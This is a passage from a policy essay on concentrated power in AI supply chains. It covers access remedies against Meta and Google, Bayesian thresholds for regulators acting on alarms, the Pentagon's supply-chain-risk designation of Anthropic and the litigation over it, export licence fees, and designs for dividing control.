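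Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a service free while ordinary European businesses paid for it. The Commission published its full reasoning in October. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, it rejected Meta's claims that competitors didn't need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban and that the fee restored real access.

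Even this unusually quick response came almost five months after the ban took effect. A large developer could wait that long, but a small one might have run out of money.

### What the remedies can do

An equal-access duty requires the owner of a channel to serve similar customers on similar terms. The WhatsApp case shows why the duty has to cover prices. Meta's complaint about free access is partly justified, since carrying messages costs money. A regulator could allow a fee that covers the cost, or one that Meta's own assistant business could pay without losing money. But equal access doesn't protect privacy, as the example of Western Union shows. Google could treat every developer in its cloud marketplace identically and still learn which models were attracting customers.

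Interoperability lets people on one service use another. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest phone-software companies to give competitors free access to the same phone functions that their own services use. An independent assistant could then read a calendar or send a message as easily as the phone maker's own. This makes switching easier but exposes more personal data to more companies, so some restrictions on access are reasonable.

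Limits on exclusive defaults are meant to reduce the advantage of reaching users first. When Judge Mehta ordered Google to share search data, he also barred it from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, though he still let it pay for default positions. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott et al., 2025), a field experiment, suggests that offering people a choice isn't enough to overcome this advantage. When the researchers made users choose a search engine, Bing's market share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. Many users whose default the researchers changed never changed it back. A limit on defaults would therefore probably work better if people tried several assistants before settling on one.

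The most drastic remedy is to stop the owner of a channel from also owning a model that competes there. Google, Meta and SpaceX would each have to sell or split off either their channels or their models. This would remove the owner's reason to favour its own model, which the other remedies leave in place. It would also give up some benefits, since companies can improve a model by training it together with the product that uses it, as SpaceX and Cursor did with Grok 4.5. In 1906 Congress banned American railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, but the Supreme Court soon let them carry the goods of companies whose shares they owned. A modern ban would therefore need to cover shareholdings.

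For Hugging Face, separation would be simplest before the purchase closes. The Justice Department could also try to make Huang's promises a binding condition of the deal.

### Refusing dangerous customers

A duty to serve everyone could force a provider to serve someone who intends harm. When OpenAI announced the Cursor cutoff, it argued that as AI became more capable, it had to be sure customers would use Astra within its terms. It had classed Astra as a critical cyber risk, so it had good reason to be careful. A provider's refusal can also limit the power of governments. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. A strict equal-access duty might have required Microsoft to keep providing those services.

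Supporters of such duties can reply that the duties have never been absolute. Carriers could refuse dangerous goods, and innkeepers could turn away violent guests. The Digital Markets Act lets companies take measures to secure their systems if those measures are necessary, proportionate and justified. A law for AI could let a provider suspend a customer immediately, as long as the provider gave its reasons to an independent reviewer within, say, two weeks and applied the same published rules to everyone.

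Review matters because most of the customers a provider refuses may be harmless. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is dangerous, and a check catches 95% of dangerous customers but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 100 harmless customers for each dangerous one. The provider might accept that, but a wrongly flagged start-up whose product depends on the model would need a quick way to appeal.

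A provider can also restrict what a customer does instead of refusing to serve them, as OpenAI does with the public version of Astra. This wouldn't settle every dispute, because a customer who has broken earlier promises may also try to get around the restrictions.

The reviewer would have to separate danger to the public from damage to the provider's business. OpenAI's complaint about xAI concerned copying a competitor's work, which can cost OpenAI money without endangering anyone else. OpenAI's notice gave both this complaint and a different worry, about Astra, as reasons for the same decision. A provider could also exaggerate a danger and keep the evidence secret on security grounds. I think a duty with a safety exception is still better than leaving providers free to refuse anyone, but only if the reviewer can see that evidence.

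## Acting on the evidence without creating a new concentration of power

Anyone who monitors AI supply chains will get more false alarms than real ones, as will a provider that screens its customers. An overseer who acts on every alarm will therefore harm many innocent companies. An overseer may also become more dangerous than anyone it monitors if it never has to give reasons for its actions.

### What an alarm is worth

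Suppose an office monitors 10,000 companies, of which 100 are abusing their position. One of its signals is an unexplained jump in rented computing power. This signal flags 90% of the abusers (90 companies) and 5% of the other 9,900 (495 companies). Only 90 of the 585 flagged companies are abusers, so a flagged company has about a 15% chance of being one.

Odds make it easier to add more evidence. Before any alarm, the odds of abuse are 1 to 99. Abusers set off the alarm 18 times as often as innocent companies do (90% ÷ 5%), so each alarm multiplies the odds by 18:

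- One alarm gives odds of 18 to 99, or 15%.
- Two give 324 to 99, or 77%.
- Three give 5,832 to 99, or 98%.

Silence counts too. If one signal sounds and another of the same quality doesn't, the chance of abuse falls to about 2%.

This multiplication works only if the alarms are independent, meaning that an innocent company that sets off one is no more likely than other innocent companies to set off the next. A mismatch in customs records and a news story based on those records are not independent, because one clerk's mistake would produce both. Suppose that, among companies that set off the first alarm, 95% of abusers and half of innocent companies also set off the second. The second alarm then multiplies the odds by only 1.9, raising the chance of abuse from 15% to 26% instead of 77%.

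Using records from different organizations helps make evidence independent but doesn't guarantee it. A utility and a chipmaker are unlikely to make the same mistake, but a company that is growing fast will buy more electricity and more chips. An analyst should therefore ask what innocent event could explain both warning signs.

The result also depends on how common abuse is, which nobody knows. If only one company in 1,000 is an abuser, a company flagged by two independent alarms has about a 25% chance of being one. There are too few leading AI developers to give a meaningful rate, so an overseer has to judge each one individually. It should write that judgement down before any alarms arrive, or it will be tempted to start from a higher probability for companies it dislikes.

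### Matching the response to the evidence

Whether a response is justified depends on the harm it would do to an innocent company and the harm it would prevent if the company were guilty. The comparison should be with the next milder response, since the overseer could always choose that instead:

threshold = extra harm to the innocent ÷ (extra harm to the innocent + extra harm prevented)

The harms below are invented, but they show how the thresholds rise.

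| Response | Harm if innocent | Harm prevented if guilty | Justified above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Compulsory disclosure | 3 | 45 | 7% |
| Independent audit | 8 | 75 | 14% |
| Temporary limits | 40 | 95 | 62% |
| Refusal of supply | 100 | 100 | 92% |

With these numbers, one alarm is barely enough to justify an audit, two justify temporary limits, and three justify cutting the company off. Cutting it off requires three alarms because doing so causes 60 more units of harm to an innocent company than a temporary limit does, and prevents only five more units of harm. The milder steps also produce new evidence. But questioning a guilty company may prompt it to delete records, so the overseer should first make sure that someone else has a copy.

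Urgency can justify imposing a restriction before an audit. If someone is copying model weights tonight, an audit next month would come too late, so a one-day halt to file transfers may be reasonable after a single alarm. Waiting can also do harm, and a temporary limit might have been appropriate during the seventeen months between Megaspeed's inspection and its blacklisting.

### Who can act at each step

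| Authority | Minerals | Chipmaking | Chips and data centres | Models and channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Private mergers and cartels, seldom a state's export policy | Mergers, cartels, exclusive deals | Mergers, pressure on customers | Mergers, orders to give competitors access |
| Export controls | China's licences | Dutch and American licences | American licences, including for rented capacity | Little, since the US repealed its control on weights |
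| Procurement | Stockpiles | Promises to buy from new factories | Government cloud contracts | Terms of use, exclusion of a supplier |
| Licensing | Permits for mines and refineries | Building and chemical permits | Land, power and pollution permits | Duties to report on or assess models |
| Courts | Rarely effective against a foreign state | Fines and injunctions on companies with local business | Review of permits; limited review of export controls | Review of exclusions and access orders |

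Akimitsu claims that competition law cannot reach the most concentrated steps because they are under foreign or state control. He points out that regulators reviewing a merger can't subpoena another state's refineries or create a second maker of lithography machines.

Past cases show that foreign ownership alone does little to stop competition authorities from acting. In 1996 the European Commission blocked a merger of platinum businesses in South Africa, although the South African authorities had not objected, and a European court upheld the decision. In the 2000s the US Justice Department fined memory makers more than $700 million for fixing prices. Samsung and Hynix, two of today's three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, paid most of it. In 2015 two chip equipment makers, Applied Materials of the US and Tokyo Electron of Japan, abandoned their merger after the Justice Department objected.

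State control is a much bigger obstacle. American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing export prices and won $147 million from a jury in 2013. An appeals court threw the case out in 2021 because Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate their prices. A lawsuit over gallium would probably meet the same defence.

Akimitsu is therefore right about minerals whose export China controls, but he goes too far on memory, packaging and chip equipment. Competition authorities can stop private companies in those markets from merging, colluding or shutting out competitors. They can't do much about a monopoly like ASML's if the company gained it by making a better machine.

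### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026, the US government used supply-chain powers against Anthropic, an American AI developer. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the military used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

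In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. He would have to justify compelling it on the grounds that national security depended on Claude, which seems hard to reconcile with calling the same product a supply-chain risk.

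Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Within about a week, roughly ten agencies had begun to cut it off. They were all following one order, so someone counting agencies could mistake their actions for ten separate judgements that Anthropic was dangerous. A message at the State Department gave the reason as "[p]er POTUS" (the president).

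On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" will do so or otherwise manipulate a product. Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court.

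On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, so its only remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. The official who wrote the memo had emailed Anthropic the morning after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin also found that the 2010 law gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

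On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority did not require malicious intent; it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority also relied on past refusals by Claude and accepted the Pentagon's worry that soldiers might die if the model refused a request during an operation.

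Lin's court saw the government's action as retaliation for speech, while the majority in Washington saw it as the result of a failed contract negotiation. The Washington judges also excused the Pentagon for skipping steps that the 2018 law requires, partly because war with Iran had begun days after the dispute reached its height. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law also requires malicious intent.

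On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In late November, the California injunction and the designation under the 2018 law were both in force. The Pentagon could still order contractors to remove Claude from their work for it.

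The government has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a company keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that a mission depends on. The Pentagon's negotiator claimed that Anthropic had expected officials to phone in real time for any exception to its limits. If that is true, a private executive whom voters can't remove could have decided what the military was allowed to do in the middle of an operation.

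But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by switching suppliers, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it do. A blacklist also limits what other companies may buy, so it deters the next developer from setting the kind of conditions that Forethought recommends in government contracts as a safeguard against coups. Anthropic told the appeals court that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

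Having two laws for the same purpose also weakened the safeguards in each. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out, the government needed to win under only one of them. Anthropic waited almost six months for Lin's final ruling, and in April the Washington court had refused to suspend the other designation in the meantime.

### Paying for an export licence

An official who can refuse a licence may also be able to charge for it. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the deal into effect. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, if the government received 25%.

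The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee to apply for a licence. In January 2026 Trump turned to a 25% import tariff that covers H200s passing through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The tariff is easier to defend in court than the original deal, in which companies would have paid for export licences. But that deal would also have been hard to challenge, because the companies wanted the licences and anyone else would have struggled to show that it had harmed them.

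If chips would help the Chinese military, they would help it just as much after Nvidia had paid the government 25% of the revenue. On sales of $10 billion, the government would collect $2.5 billion, which gives it a reason to approve exports that its own security staff oppose. Private deals also let officials offer one company better terms than another. Supporters can argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and that the public deserves a share of the profit.

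In a fairer system, Congress would set the charge, apply it equally to every exporter and send the money to the general budget. The people who judge the security risk should have no say over the revenue.

### The White House Accord

Four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration had blacklisted the company. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

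Companies made similar promises to President Biden in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those promises. The average score was a little over 50%, and only 17% for protecting model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders had no way to tell.

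Voluntary promises have some value because they can take effect much faster than a law, and a regulator can sometimes punish a company for deceiving customers about them. The accord will be worth more if an auditor publishes a finding that a company wanted to keep private, or if a board committee delays a profitable release. Independent auditors would need the right to publish, which the evaluators embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic have only in part.

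The accord does much less to check the government. Trump promised to name someone to oversee it, and his administration also buys from the signatories and decides where Nvidia may sell its chips. A company in Anthropic's position had an obvious reason to sign, whatever it thought of the terms. An auditor who examines only the companies would miss a White House demand for a model with fewer restrictions.

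### Dividing control

| Design | What it makes harder | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Several approvers | Abuse by one official | One person appoints them all |
| Independent courts | Punishment without evidence | They defer to the executive or rule too late |
| Public logs | Secret favours | Officials leave out the important entries |
| Time limits | Permanent emergency measures | Renewal becomes routine |
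| Multinational bodies | Abuse by one state | A powerful member acts alone |
| Compute spread among developers | Capture of the whole supply | More targets for thieves; all answer to one government |

Suppose each of five officials has a 10% chance of approving an abusive order. If any one of them can authorise it, the chance that someone will is 41%. If three have to agree, it falls to 0.9%. These figures assume that the officials decide independently. If all five owe their jobs to the same president, they may all give in to the same pressure, and the chance could be close to 10% even when three have to agree. Requiring all five to agree would go too far, since one stubborn or absent official could block a justified order.

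Courts and logs work better together because judges need records. A federal judge recently ordered the Pentagon to preserve internal emails and other material about Project Meridian, a technology panel. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports that she thought the department's earlier promise to keep them relied on trust without verification. The outlet also reports that Trump has told federal contractors to notify and cooperate with the White House when Congress asks for information about their work. A log of government demands on AI companies should therefore go directly to a court or legislature, with a public version after a short delay.

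Hegseth's designation of Anthropic took effect immediately and had no end date. A law could make such an order lapse after 30 days unless an independent judge renewed it, so the government would have to produce its evidence within a month. The judge matters as much as the deadline, because officials could otherwise keep renewing their own orders. American presidents can renew national emergencies themselves, and they have kept one over Iran going since 1979.

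A multinational body could hold some of the keys to a chip-licensing system, or keep a register that no single government could edit. Until 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, and a member that wanted an exception needed the others' consent. This made it harder for each government to favour its own companies, though it also caused long arguments. A shared institution can't restrain a member that has enough leverage of its own. In 2018, SWIFT cut off some Iranian banks under pressure from the United States, even though the EU opposed the US sanctions.

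Spreading compute among more developers reduces the risk of capture but raises the risk of theft. If each developer has a 5% chance a year of losing its best model to thieves, the chance that at least one of five developers loses its model is 23%. Having more suppliers also weakens each one's ability to say no. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Competition protects customers from depending on any one developer, but it can also help a government find one that will accept its terms.

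### Central control, diffusion or competition

People who want tighter central control of AI point to its most dangerous capabilities. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, each additional person or organization with a copy would add to the risk, and nobody could undo the damage. A few sites are easier to protect and inspect than hundreds. Companies racing each other may also cut corners on safety. And an elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to decide how much danger the public should accept.

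Advocates of wide diffusion reply that whoever runs the central system would be best placed to use it to seize power. Elections offer little protection if the government can use the system to stay in office. If many people have comparable models, plotters can't count on exclusive access, and a defence secretary can't withdraw a model that a newspaper has already downloaded.

Supporters of competition law want several strong suppliers without giving everyone dangerous capabilities. Authorities can block a merger before anyone has abused the power it would create, and companies can challenge those decisions in court. Equal-access duties would extend this approach to the channels that bring AI to users. The main weakness of competition law is that it is slow, and a leading developer could pull far ahead during a two-year investigation. Competition among American companies also gives other countries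 little protection from the US government.

Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between these positions:

- **Harm from additional holders.** If serious attacks rise each time open-weight models catch up with closed ones in cyber capabilities, the case for central control of those capabilities becomes stronger. If defenders use the same models to repair software faster than attackers can exploit it, the case for diffusion does.
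- **The size of the lead.** If competitors stay within a few months of the best model, competition law has time to work. If the lead grows to several years, neither competition law nor the spread of older models will offer much protection, and checks inside the leading developer will matter most.
- **The overseer's record.** Researchers could compare how often a government restricts companies that criticise it with how often it restricts similar companies that don't, and how often independent reviewers reverse its decisions. A strong bias against critics would count heavily against central control.
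- **The effect of remedies.** If customers switch suppliers and new developers survive after an access order or a blocked merger, competition law deserves more trust.

The overseer's record is the hardest of these to obtain, because export licensing is mostly secret and companies that give in to private threats leave no court cases to count.
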